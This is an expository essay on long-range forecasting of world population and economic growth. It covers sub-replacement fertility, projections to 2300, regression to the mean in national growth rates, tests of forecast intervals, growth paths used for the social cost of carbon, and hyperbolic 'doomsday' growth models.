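Some economists think the UN's projections are still too high. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, 1.3 billion lower and nearly 30 years sooner than in the UN's central projection. They argue that world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement for the first time in history.

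*Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* puts the replacement rate for the whole world at about 2.2 births per woman rather than 2.1, because of child mortality and unusual ratios of boys to girls in some countries. The UN's central figure for world fertility in 2026 is 2.23, but the paper estimates at most 2.19 after adding newer birth statistics from countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines. It warns against treating 2026 as the exact year world fertility falls below replacement, since the data could easily be wrong by more than a few hundredths of a child.

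The gap between projected and recorded births is stronger evidence. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that women in 37 countries with recent data had about 1.65 million fewer babies than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. That is a large error within a few years of the projection, and it is in the same direction as most of the errors since the 1950s.

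The decline has also spread beyond rich countries. Fertility in 2025 was an estimated 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.52 in Brazil. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and territories from 1950 to 2023, splitting each one's fertility into a component common to all and a trend of its own. The common component peaked in 1978. The individual trend is downward in 219 of the 236, with no sign of leveling off.

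They conjecture that modern life as a whole makes a third child expensive, while having none has few drawbacks. Because people have whole numbers of children, the average can move quickly. If half the women in a cohort each have one fewer child, a rate of 1.8 becomes 1.3. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) suggests birth control as another possible reason for the turn in 1978, allowing for delays in its spread.

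The forecast of an early peak assumes that these trends continue, but fitting a trend to past data can't reveal a coming reversal. Fitting the same model to western countries in 1938 would also have shown downward trends in most of them. The UN's "low" scenario, which eventually assumes half a child fewer per woman than its central one, peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's central expectation is therefore close to the UN's low-end case.

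### Projections to 2300

Most projections stop at 2100. Samir KC, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, has extended four of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways by two more centuries. Climate researchers widely use these scenarios to describe different ways the world might develop. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes the results. In each extended scenario, all countries gradually approach one common fertility level and one common life expectancy, but the fertility level differs from scenario to scenario.

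In the central scenario, world population peaks around 2080, falls only 2.4 percent to about 10 billion by 2100, and then falls a further 58 percent to 4.2 billion by 2300. Across the scenarios, the highest population is 1.6 times the lowest in 2100 and 16 times the lowest in 2300, when one scenario has more than 15 billion people and two others have about 1 billion.

The reason is compounding over generations. If fertility stays at F children per woman and replacement is 2.1, each generation is F ÷ 2.1 times the size of the one before. With 30 years between generations, the population after h years is its starting size multiplied by:

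**(F ÷ 2.1)^(h ÷ 30)**

Two hundred years is about 6.7 generations. At a fertility of 1.5, each generation is 71 percent the size of the last, so after 200 years a generation would be about 11 percent the size of the first.

| Children per woman | Share of the starting population left after 100 years | After 200 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 11% | 3% |
| 1.75 | 54% | 30% | 16% |
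| 2.0 | 85% | 72% | 61% |
| 2.3 | 135% | 183% | 248% |

If the world has 10 billion people in 2100, fertility of 1.5 children per woman would leave about 1.1 billion in 2300, and fertility of 2.0 would leave about 7.2 billion. KC used the same two values as variants of his central scenario, in which fertility settles at 1.75. That scenario keeps 42 percent of the 2100 population, rather than the 30 percent in the table. The simple formula leaves out population momentum and the time countries take to reach the common fertility level. In KC's central scenario, 23 countries with 28 percent of the world's people are still growing in 2100.

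The formula also shows that a modest difference in fertility can produce a sixteenfold range. The ratio between the highest and lowest scenarios widens tenfold between 2100 and 2300, which requires fertility to be only about 40 percent higher in one than in the other, for example 2.1 children per woman against 1.5. Countries with fertility near each of those levels exist today. Nobody can tell from current data whether fertility in 2200 will be near 2.1, near 1.5, or near neither.

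KC's scenarios range from 1 to 15 billion people but have no probabilities attached, so the range is not a forecast interval. Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* reports on a probabilistic study in the *International Journal of Forecasting* that gives a similarly wide range for 2300, from 2 to 26 billion. The study's median falls from 11.1 billion in 2100 to 10.4 billion in 2200 and 7.5 billion in 2300. The 2300 median is almost 80 percent higher than KC's central figure. Both studies put long-run fertility below replacement, but they differ in how far below it settles and how soon.

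### Whether low fertility will last

The long-range figures therefore depend mostly on whether fertility recovers once it has become low. The evidence from recent decades on annual birth rates is mostly discouraging. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) examines 55 countries and territories whose total fertility rate had dropped below 1.5 by 2006, including Japan, China, Russia and most of Europe. In 40 of them the rate later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but in 32 of those 40 it has since fallen back below 1.5. Much of the rise came from women having children they had postponed. The study projects more countries below 1.5 in the years to 2038 than the UN does.

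Completed family size is a better test, because postponement doesn't affect it. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, count how many children each cohort of women had by the end of their childbearing years. They find that where this number has fallen low, it has not gone back up. More women are childless, and those who become mothers have smaller families. Policies to encourage births can noticeably raise annual fertility figures while barely changing how many children women have over their lives. Geruso and Spears conclude that lasting low fertility is likely, but not certain.

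The baby boom is the obvious counterexample, since completed family size rose by nearly one child per woman. But women before the boom still averaged slightly more than two children each. The boom shows that fertility can rise sharply and unexpectedly, but it is weaker evidence that fertility can rise from 1.3 or 1.5 to 2.1 and stay there, which no large country has yet done. The UN estimates a 0.1 percent chance that the 24 countries with fertility under 1.4 and already shrinking populations will return to replacement within 30 years.

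Few countries, however, have had fertility rates below 1.5 children per woman for much longer than a generation, and a projection to 2300 covers nine generations.

Geruso and Spears (2023) warn longtermists that there may not be very many future people even if humanity avoids disaster, because fertility rates that are already normal in much of the world would make the population shrink quickly. They add that a very small population might not survive a threat that a larger one could withstand.

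Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, ran the cohort-component method far past 2100, both with fertility staying below replacement and with fertility recovering. If fertility returns to replacement, the population eventually levels off at a size that depends on when the recovery starts. If fertility never recovers, the period in which more than 2 billion people are alive lasts only about 400 years, and about four-fifths of all births, past and future, have already happened.

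A rough calculation gives a similar answer. About 134 million babies are born each year, or some 4 billion per 30-year generation. At 1.75 children per woman, each generation is 1.75 ÷ 2.1, or 83 percent, as large as the one before, so future births total 4 billion × (1 + 0.83 + 0.83² + …). This sum never exceeds 24 billion, however long the Earth stays habitable. The limit is 14 billion at 1.5 children per woman and 84 billion at 2.0. All three limits are below 100 billion, the lowest estimate of future lives that Greaves and colleagues mention.

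These limits apply only if fertility stays low forever, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound on current evidence, but they name AI and changes in the makeup of the population as things that could overturn their outlook. As an example of the second, suppose that 1 percent of people belong to communities with three children per woman, that women in the rest of the population have 1.5, and that children have families the size of their parents'. After 200 years, the communities are almost eleven times their original size and the rest of the population is about a tenth of its original size. The two groups are then roughly equal, and the total population is 21 percent of what it was and growing again.

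This requires children to stay in those communities, or at least to keep having large families after they leave. If 30 percent of each generation left and had 1.5 children per woman like everyone else, the communities would only replace themselves. The total population would then keep falling until it reached a few percent of its original size.

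## Long-run forecasts of economic growth

Demographers can base their forecasts partly on people who are already alive. Economic forecasters have less to start from, because what the world produces in 30 years will depend on investments, policies and inventions that do not exist yet.

Economists usually forecast income per head, which is a country's gross domestic product (GDP) divided by its population and adjusted for inflation. GDP is the value of everything the country produces in a year. If income per head grows by 1 percent a year, it is 2.7 times as high after a century. At 2 percent it is 7.2 times as high, and at 3 percent it is 19 times as high.

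### How economists make century forecasts

The simplest way to forecast growth is to assume that the past average rate will continue. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, imagine a forecaster who knows only that Danish income per head grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1890 to 1916. Growth at that rate from $3,891 in 1916, in 1990 dollars, gives $23,212 in 2010. The actual figure was $23,513, so the forecast was only about 1 percent too low after 94 years. This accuracy was largely luck, since the error formula for a random walk with drift, with 26 years of data and shocks of 3 percent a year, gives a typical error of nearly a factor of two.

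The same method gives absurd results for fast-growing countries. When Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, forecast each country from its own history alone, they projected that South Korea's income per head would be more than six times that of the United States after 100 years.

Many projections avoid this by assuming that poor countries grow faster than rich ones until they catch up. The result then depends on how fast the gap closes. A country with a quarter of the income of the richest countries would reach 83 percent of their income after a century if the gap, measured in logarithms, halved every 35 years, but only 36 percent if it took 233 years to halve. Müller and colleagues estimate a median of 233 years for how long a country takes to lose half its distance from its long-run relative position. Of the countries in the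 poorest quarter between 1960 and 1988, 79 percent were still there between 1989 and 2017, and none had reached the richer half.

Full catch-up within this century is therefore a demanding assumption. In the main scenario of *Prosperity within Limits* (2026), every country reaches an income of €60,000 per head by 2100, close to the level of the richest countries today. This income path is a projection rather than a forecast, because the study examines whether the world could achieve it while keeping warming below 2°C.

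Economists can also forecast long-run growth by surveying other economists. They usually ask each one for a low, a central and a high estimate, then combine the answers. Experts can allow for developments that have no precedent in the data, but they may give too much weight to recent years.

The most elaborate method fits slow-moving trends to the data. Müller and Watson's version describes a series with a small number of slow waves. With 48 years of data and eight waves, the slowest wave has a cycle of 96 years and the fastest has a cycle of 12, so most business-cycle fluctuations drop out. The method uses these waves to estimate average growth over the coming decades and a range around it. It can allow for growth that returns quickly to its average, growth that wanders without limit, or something in between.

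### Two famous forecasts

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. This implies annual growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Based on the growth rates that Müller and colleagues report, income per head in the United States in 2017 was about six times its 1930 level. If growth continued at its 1991–2017 pace of 1.5 percent, income per head would be a little over seven times its 1930 level in 2030. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is similar.

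Keynes made his prediction early in the Great Depression, when many people expected lasting decline. He assumed there would be no important wars and no important increase in population. Both assumptions failed, but the rich countries still grew, despite events that he thought could prevent it.

Keynes was wrong about working hours. He expected people to need so little work that a 15-hour week might be enough to share out the remaining jobs. Full-time workers in rich countries still usually work 35 to 40 hours, because people have taken most of the gains from growth as more goods and services instead of more free time. Income can therefore be forecast correctly without knowing how people will use it. Estimates in which humanity settles other star systems assume that people will become rich enough to do it and that they will choose to.

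The American economist Paul Samuelson made a much worse forecast about the Soviet Union. In the 1961 edition of his textbook, *Economics*, he put Soviet output at about half of American output and suggested that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one as early as 1984, or perhaps by 1997. To do so, it had to grow faster than the American economy by about 3 percentage points a year for the earlier date, or about 2 for the later one. In the 1980 edition, he moved the dates to 2002 and 2012. Soviet growth had already slowed by 1980, and the country broke up in 1991.

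### Why fast growth rarely lasts

Samuelson treated rapid growth in one period as a lasting feature of the country. Easterly, Kremer, Pritchett and Summers tested that idea in 1993 by comparing countries' growth in one decade with their growth in the next. If differences in growth between countries persisted, the correlation would be close to 1. They found a correlation of 0.21 between the 1960s and the 1970s, and 0.31 between the 1970s and the 1980s. Pritchett and Summers repeated the comparison with newer data covering up to 142 countries.

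| Growth in | Compared with growth in | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1970s | 0.34 |
| 1970s | 1980s | 0.34 |
| 1980s | 1990s | 0.36 |
| 1990s | 2000s | 0.24 |
| 1960s | 1990s | 0.15 |
| 1970s | 2000s | −0.02 |

A correlation of 0.34 means that growth in one decade accounts for only about 11 percent of the differences in growth between countries in the next. With a gap of two decades, past growth is almost useless for predicting later growth.

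This pattern is called regression to the mean. Very fast growth usually reflects lasting strengths together with temporary good fortune, and the good fortune tends to run out. A rough rule for the next decade is:

**expected growth = world average + 0.3 × (the country's recent growth − world average)**

Pure extrapolation would replace the 0.3 with 1. Climate, geography and institutions change slowly, so if they determined growth rates, those rates would persist more than they do. Pritchett and Summers conclude that such features affect how rich a country becomes more than how fast it grows over the long run.

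They applied a fuller version of the rule, which also accounts for a country's income, to China. Chinese income per head had grown by 9.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2010. Continued growth at that rate would have raised the economy from $8.9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033. Their rule gave growth of 5.0 percent a year for the first decade and 3.3 percent for the second, which would bring the economy to $21 trillion in 2033. According to China's official statistics, income per head grew by a little under 6 percent a year from 2013 to 2023, which is closer to their forecast of 5.0 percent than to the 7 percent many forecasters had expected.

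Professional forecasters allow for some slowdown, but historically not enough. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) 2013 forecasts implied that about 48 percent of the differences in countries' past growth would persist over the next few years, whereas about 26 percent had persisted over a similar earlier period. An IMF article describes longer-range forecasts as repeatedly too optimistic. Forecasters raised their long-term forecasts for many large economies before the 2008 financial crisis and lowered them afterwards, which suggests that they were partly following recent growth.

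East Asia Forum's *Asiaphoria or Asiaphobia* (2014) objects that China and India are not typical. Neither country's output fell in any year during a period when US output fell in five years. The article also calls Denmark a red herring because it was already rich in 1910, with about three-quarters of US income per head.

The point about Denmark is fair, and Pritchett and Summers largely accept it. They explain that extrapolation worked there because Danish growth was already close to the world average, so regression to the mean gave nearly the same forecast. Their case about China rests on the cross-country data. Steady growth in the past is also weak evidence that it will continue. Brazil grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980 before a long stagnation, and Japan's rapid growth ended abruptly around 1991. Pritchett and Summers, however, found that booms last longer than slumps. About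 44 percent of above-average growth carried over into the next decade, compared with 7 percent of below-average growth.

Regression to the mean helps forecast one country's growth because that growth tends to return to the world average. The world as a whole has no such outside reference point. Growth of around 2 percent in the leading countries has lasted for more than a century, but comparisons between countries cannot show whether that rate will continue. Arguments about humanity's long-run future depend on average growth, not on which countries are ahead.

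### Testing the forecast ranges

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2021) ran what they believe is the first test of long-range economic forecasts using annual data. For income per head, they used records from 1871 to 2017 for 17 mostly rich countries. They used the first 48 years, 1871 to 1918, to forecast average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, with an interval meant to contain the outcome 68 percent of the time. They then moved forward one year and repeated this until the data ran out.

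This gave 90 forecasts per country at 10 years, 75 at 25 years and 50 at 50 years. They repeated the procedure with five statistical models, using each model once with all the past data and once with only the latest 48 years. This produced 170 sets of forecasts at each horizon (17 countries × 5 models × 2 choices of data). They counted a set's coverage as near the target if it was between 58 and 78 percent.

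The table also shows their results for four other series, which cover 8 to 23 countries.

| | Median coverage at 10 / 25 / 50 years | Share of sets near the target at 10 / 25 / 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head, growth | 72% / 74% / 57% | 0.58 / 0.31 / 0.19 |
| Labor productivity, growth | 75% / 67% / 69% | 0.35 / 0.25 / 0.17 |
| Inflation | 75% / 65% / 58% | 0.36 / 0.29 / 0.12 |
| Long-term interest rates | 43% / 25% / 24% | 0.13 / 0.02 / 0.07 |
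| Short-term interest rates | 43% / 27% / 29% | 0.16 / 0.04 / 0.08 |

For income growth, median coverage is close to the 68 percent target at 10 and 25 years and somewhat below it at 50. But coverage varies widely between countries and models. At 50 years, it was well above or well below the target in four sets out of five. Even the most successful model, which estimates from the data how far growth drifts, had coverage near the target in only 46 percent of its sets across all horizons. In about a sixth of its sets, fewer than 38 percent of outcomes fell inside the intervals.

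Part of the decline from 0.58 to 0.19 would have occurred even with perfect intervals, because the data contain only nine non-overlapping 10-year periods, three 25-year periods and one 50-year period. If each interval really had a 68 percent chance of containing the outcome, the measured coverage would land between 58 and 78 percent about 52 percent of the time with nine independent tests and 44 percent of the time with three. With one test it would never do so, because coverage could only be 0 or 100 percent. Overlapping forecasts can produce values in between, so these figures are only a rough benchmark, but they are close enough to the measured ones that the test cannot show whether 50-year intervals are much worse than 10-year ones.

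Coverage also depends on the sample period. When Lunsford and West used only data from 1919 onward, with the first forecast beginning in 1967, median coverage for income growth rose to 79 percent at 10 years and 96 percent at 25, which means the intervals were too wide. The models were estimated on data that included the Depression and the Second World War, and the following decades were calmer.

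The forecasts failed much more clearly on interest rates. At 25 and 50 years, the typical 68 percent interval contained the average interest rate less than a third of the time. As in Müller and Watson's test on Treasury bills, the models that assumed a quick return to an average did worst. A random walk, which projected the latest rate forward, had a median coverage of 66 percent for short-term rates but only 34 percent for long-term rates.

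### Ranges for the next hundred years

Müller and colleagues made century-long forecasts using data from 1900 to 2017 for 113 countries, which have 97 percent of the world's people. Their model divides each country's income per head into a path common to all countries and the country's own deviation from it. Growth along the common path can drift slowly, and the deviations tend to fade, some within decades and others over centuries. Using data from many countries keeps the model from projecting South Korea's boom forward indefinitely.

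Their median forecast is that world income per person will grow by 2.0 percent a year over 100 years, reaching about 7.5 times its current level. They give a 67 percent chance that growth will average between 1.1 and 3.0 percent a year, which would raise income to between 3 and 19 times today's level.

The width of the range depends partly on judgment. A key setting in the model controls how far the common growth rate can wander over the decades, and 118 years of data provide very little evidence about its value, so the model's designers chose one they considered reasonable. Halving it narrowed the range to 1.5–2.9 percent, and raising it by half widened the range to 0.7–3.1 percent, or incomes between 2 and 22 times today's.

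They also tested the model by using only data up to 1977 to forecast each country's position relative to the common path over the next 20, 30 and 40 years. A quarter of the outcomes should have fallen in the lowest quarter of the forecast distribution. About half did, so the forecasts were too optimistic for many countries. Forecasts made with data up to 1987 and 1997 did better. The outcomes for the common path, which matters most for the world total, were not unusual given the forecasts, but there were only six overlapping forecasts to check.

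Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, compared a survey of economists with a slow-trend statistical method. Their main estimate for 2010–2100 is median growth of 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, there is a two-thirds chance of growth between 1.0 and 3.2 percent, almost the same range as in the 113-country model. Both methods gave much more uncertainty than the standard climate-damage studies of the time. With growth this uncertain, the paper's estimated chance that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in the most severe standard climate scenario is more than 35 percent.

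The agreement between experts and statistical models is only partly reassuring, because the experts know the same history that the models use. The two differ more at longer horizons, where experts can expect growth to slow for reasons not yet visible in the data.

### Three hundred years and the social cost of carbon

Some of the longest economic projections in practical use come from climate policy. The US government has weighed the benefits of regulations such as fuel economy standards using the social cost of carbon, which is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Social Cost of Carbon* that the calculation has to include damage 200 to 300 years ahead because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long, but most economic projections stop in 2100.

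For years the government extended its projections from 2100 to 2300 with a simple rule. It gave five scenarios equal probability and assumed that the growth rates of GDP and population would each fall in a straight line from their 2100 values to zero in 2300. An economy growing by 1.5 percent a year in 2100 would then be about 4.5 times as large in 2300, compared with 20 times as large if growth had stayed at 1.5 percent. A 2017 review by the National Academies noted that the government had given no reason for the rule or the equal weights.

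Rennert and colleagues replaced the rule with thousands of possible paths from the 113-country model, extended to 2300. Some of the paths became implausible over such a long period. A country whose income per head grew by 5 percent a year until 2300 would become more than 800,000 times as rich, with an average income above $10 billion. One whose income per head shrank by 1 percent a year would lose more than 90 percent of it.

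They therefore put limits on the paths. For periods of up to 150 years, they looked up the fastest and slowest sustained growth that any country had recorded. Over 50 years, for example, the extremes were 7.0 percent a year in Equatorial Guinea and −2.4 percent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For longer periods, they also used the extremes from an expert survey, 5.1 percent and −0.88 percent, and applied the looser limit at each horizon. Rennert and colleagues report that the limits changed less than 1 percent of the values at each end. The limits are very loose, since growth of 5.1 percent a year until 2300 would multiply income about a million times. But they rule out the explosive growth that some economists think AI could cause.

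The expert survey also shaped the central projection. Ten economists who study growth gave estimates, and nine of them first took a test in which they gave ranges for 11 quantities from their field whose true values the organizers knew. Six of the nine gave ranges that were statistically consistent with the true values. This was a good result, because about three-quarters of the 530 experts in 49 earlier surveys of this kind would have failed the same standard. One set of combined results counted only those six, with more weight for those whose ranges were accurate and narrow. But doing well on questions that already have answers is not evidence of skill at forecasting the year 2300.

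*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) uses the finished projections. In the median case, world income per head grows by an average of 0.88 percent a year from 2020 to 2300, less than half the rate that the statistical model alone gives for the first century. Growth in the model tends to return to about 1.9 percent a year, so most of the slowdown probably comes from the experts' views.

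| World income per head | Average growth, 2020–2300 | Multiple of the 2020 level in 2300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.17% a year | 1.6 |
| Median | 0.88% a year | 12 |
| 95th percentile | 2.7% a year | 1,700 |

The highest figure in the last column is about 1,000 times the lowest, whereas the corresponding range for world population in 2300, from 2.8 to 21 billion, spans a factor of only 7.5. The low end of the economic range matters for estimates of a vast future in space, because the projections give a 5 percent chance that the world will be at most 1.6 times as rich in 2300 as it was in 2020. Such a world might still settle space later, but a forecaster could not assume that it would.

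The social cost of carbon can still be usefully estimated despite a thousandfold uncertainty about income, because discounting gives less weight to damage further in the future. The discount rate rises with growth, on the assumption that an extra dollar matters less to richer people. In the main version, the discount rate is roughly 0.2 percent plus 1.24 times the growth rate.

Suppose climate change costs the world 1 percent of its income in 2300. If growth is 0.17 percent a year, income in 2300 is 1.6 times today's and the discount rate is 0.41 percent, so the present value of the damage is about 0.5 percent of today's income. If growth is 2.7 percent, income is 1,700 times today's but the discount rate is 3.5 percent, so the present value is about 0.1 percent of today's income. Income in 2300 is about a thousand times higher with faster growth, but the present value of the damage is about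 a fifth as large.

The discount rate adds further uncertainty. The 2022 study estimates the social cost of carbon at $185 a ton with a near-term discount rate of 2 percent and $80 with a rate of 3 percent. Economists base the discount rate partly on interest rates, the series for which Lunsford and West's long-range intervals performed worst.

The case for prioritizing AI does not have the same protection, because it gives future lives full weight.

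## Models in which growth keeps accelerating

The forecasts in the last section treat growth of around 2 percent a year in income per head as normal, but growth has sped up over thousands of years. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings probably took millennia. Some researchers have therefore fitted models in which a population or economy grows faster as it gets larger. If these models are extended far enough, the population or economy becomes infinite on a particular date, often in this century.

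### How growth can reach infinity on a fixed date

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas exponential growth has a constant growth rate and a constant doubling time. A population growing hyperbolically that doubles in 50 years would double again in 25, then in 12.5, and so on. These times add up to 100 years, so the population would double infinitely many times within a century.

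Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses a more general equation. If y is the size of the population or economy and s is a constant, then

**growth rate = s × y^B**

The exponent B measures how strongly growth responds to size. It is 0 for exponential growth and 1 for the hyperbolic case above. For any positive B, the quantity y^(−B) falls by s × B every year, in a straight line, and y becomes infinite when that line reaches zero. If this happens at date T, the solution is

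**y = (s × B × (T − t))^(−1/B)**

Putting this back into the first equation gives a growth rate of 1 ÷ (B × (T − t)). The number of years left, T − t, is therefore 1 ÷ (B × the current growth rate). If B is 1 and growth is 2 percent, 50 years are left.

No real population or economy can become infinite, so every such model has to fail before its date.

### The 1960 equation

The physicist Heinz von Foerster, working with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot at the University of Illinois, published the best-known model of this kind in 1960. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most species, but that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula, where N is the number of people and t is the year:

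**N = 1.79 × 10^11 ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99**

Von Foerster's 1960 paper gave the date of infinite population as Friday, November 13, 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the prediction to come true and thought society would find a way to hold the population steady. The 1960 paper discussed heavy taxes on large families to bring the average down to a little over two children. Fertility has since fallen to about that level, and in most countries this happened without such taxes.

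The formula typically differed from the historical estimates by only 7 percent. The three researchers also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the data of their own times. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The estimates get closer to a single date as the data accumulate, which looks like strong confirmation.

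The next table compares the formula's results with the actual figures. Those up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), and the later ones are UN estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | −8% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | −11% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | −11% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | −6% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.16 | +12% |
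| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | +56% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | +240% |

For 40 years the formula's estimates stayed within about 12 percent of the actual population, a smaller error than many country projections have had over 20 years. Twenty years later, its estimate was too high by a factor of more than three. For the start of 2026, it gave a population of 205 billion.

The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction before the total population did. In the mid-1980s the formula required growth of about 2.4 percent a year, but the actual rate was 1.8 percent. The total was still ahead of the formula because the population had grown faster than required in the 1960s. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. By 2000 the formula required 3.7 percent a year, nearly three times the actual rate.

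### Why more income stopped producing more people

Kremer, an economist, explained both the long acceleration and its end. His simple model has two parts:

1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the number of people.
2. Better technology lets the same land feed more people, and the population grows until income per head is back where it started.

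Together, these make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, which is the equation above with B equal to 1. Kremer tested this on 37 population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. If that relationship had continued from the 5.33 billion people alive in 1990, population would have become infinite in about 2026. This date and von Foerster's come from overlapping estimates of the same history, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

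Kremer did not expect this, because the simple model assumes that population responds instantly to better technology. In his fuller model, population can grow only so fast, and once technology improves faster than that, income per head rises. When people are poor, rising income leads to more surviving children. At high incomes, people have fewer children as income rises, because parents' time becomes more valuable, especially as women's wages rise, and families spend more on educating each child. Population growth then slows while technology continues to improve.

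World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, before Kremer wrote, so he was partly explaining a slowdown that had already begun. But his model implied that growth would keep slowing as people became richer, and the growth rate has since fallen to about half its peak.

The doomsday formula failed because extra income stopped leading to extra people. Its failure is evidence against any model that depends on that step, and it shows that a model can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. It is much weaker evidence against a model in which extra output produces new ideas in some other way.

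*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) finds that population grew hyperbolically only between 1700 and 2000, on a curve that reaches infinity in 2030. It modifies the curve so that population instead peaks that year at 8.23 billion. The new curve fits the data up to 2023 well. But the population was already 8.06 billion in 2023 and growing by a little under 1 percent a year, which would take it past 8.23 billion by about 2026. The UN's central projection has it growing until the 2080s.

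### From people to output

Economists who still take acceleration seriously mostly look at gross world product, the GDP of the whole world. Unlike births, output did not stop responding to income, and it is a better guide to how much a society can invest in new ideas.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman fitted the general equation to output from 10,000 BC to 2019, with random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. He did this at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research. He estimated B at 0.55, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. Starting from 2019, the fitted model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063. In the model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69.

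The range allows for random shocks and for error in the fitted numbers, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. The last 60 years of population data suggest that this possibility matters most. The equation also fits recent growth poorly. With B at 0.55 and 28 years left, it implies growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but output had grown by an average of 3.7 percent a year since 2000. Growth has since been around 3 percent. If B is right but growth is 3 percent, the formula gives about 61 years left, which moves the date of infinite output to the late 2080s.

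Roodman tested the model by repeatedly fitting it to the data up to one date and comparing its forecast with the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than about nine in ten of the model's simulations. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations. He concluded that the model could not fully account for the Industrial Revolution, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

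*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) instead describes history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, separated by jumps to a faster rate. In this account, the economy doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and about every 909 years under farming. The underlying doubling time is 6.3 years in the industrial period, which Hanson thought was still taking over.

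A sum of four exponential curves missed the data by 1.8 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The exponentials had an advantage in this comparison because four curves have more adjustable parameters than one. But Roodman also found that the 19th century broke with the earlier trend, which fits Hanson's account better than a single smooth acceleration.

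Hanson's forecast of the next jump in growth rests on only three earlier ones, the rise of hunting, farming and industry, and treats them as draws from one distribution. The first jump is measured from animal brain growth. Each mode was about 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. Hanson expected the doubling time of the industrial mode to approach 6.3 years, and dividing that by the same factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode. Hanson thought the change might come within a century. The forecast for the industrial period itself has not been very accurate so far. Hanson put the current doubling time at about 15 years and expected it to shorten, but output took 19 years to double after 2000.

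| Fit | What it measures | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | Population to 1958 | 2026, give or take 5.5 years |
| Hanson, best hyperbola | Output to 2000 | 2004 |
| Yakovenko, before his correction | Population, 1700–2000 | 2030 |
| Roodman | Output to 2019 | 2047, give or take 16 years |

Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the singularity at 2052, give or take 10 years, for both population and economic output. They interpret it as a sign that the world is moving into a different kind of growth, and think the change began when population growth peaked around 1970. This is a reasonable reading of an impossible forecast, but it leaves open whether growth will then speed up, level off or collapse.

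### How good the ancient data are

The early figures are rough guesses. Roodman's output for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, the standard estimate of subsistence income. Most output series before 1800 are built this way, so they mainly restate the population series. McEvedy and Jones, whose population estimates most of these studies use, wrote of their earliest figures that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Different compilers often agree, but Equitable Growth, a research organization that hosts notes on economist Brad DeLong's output series, cautions that agreement does not make the estimates correct.

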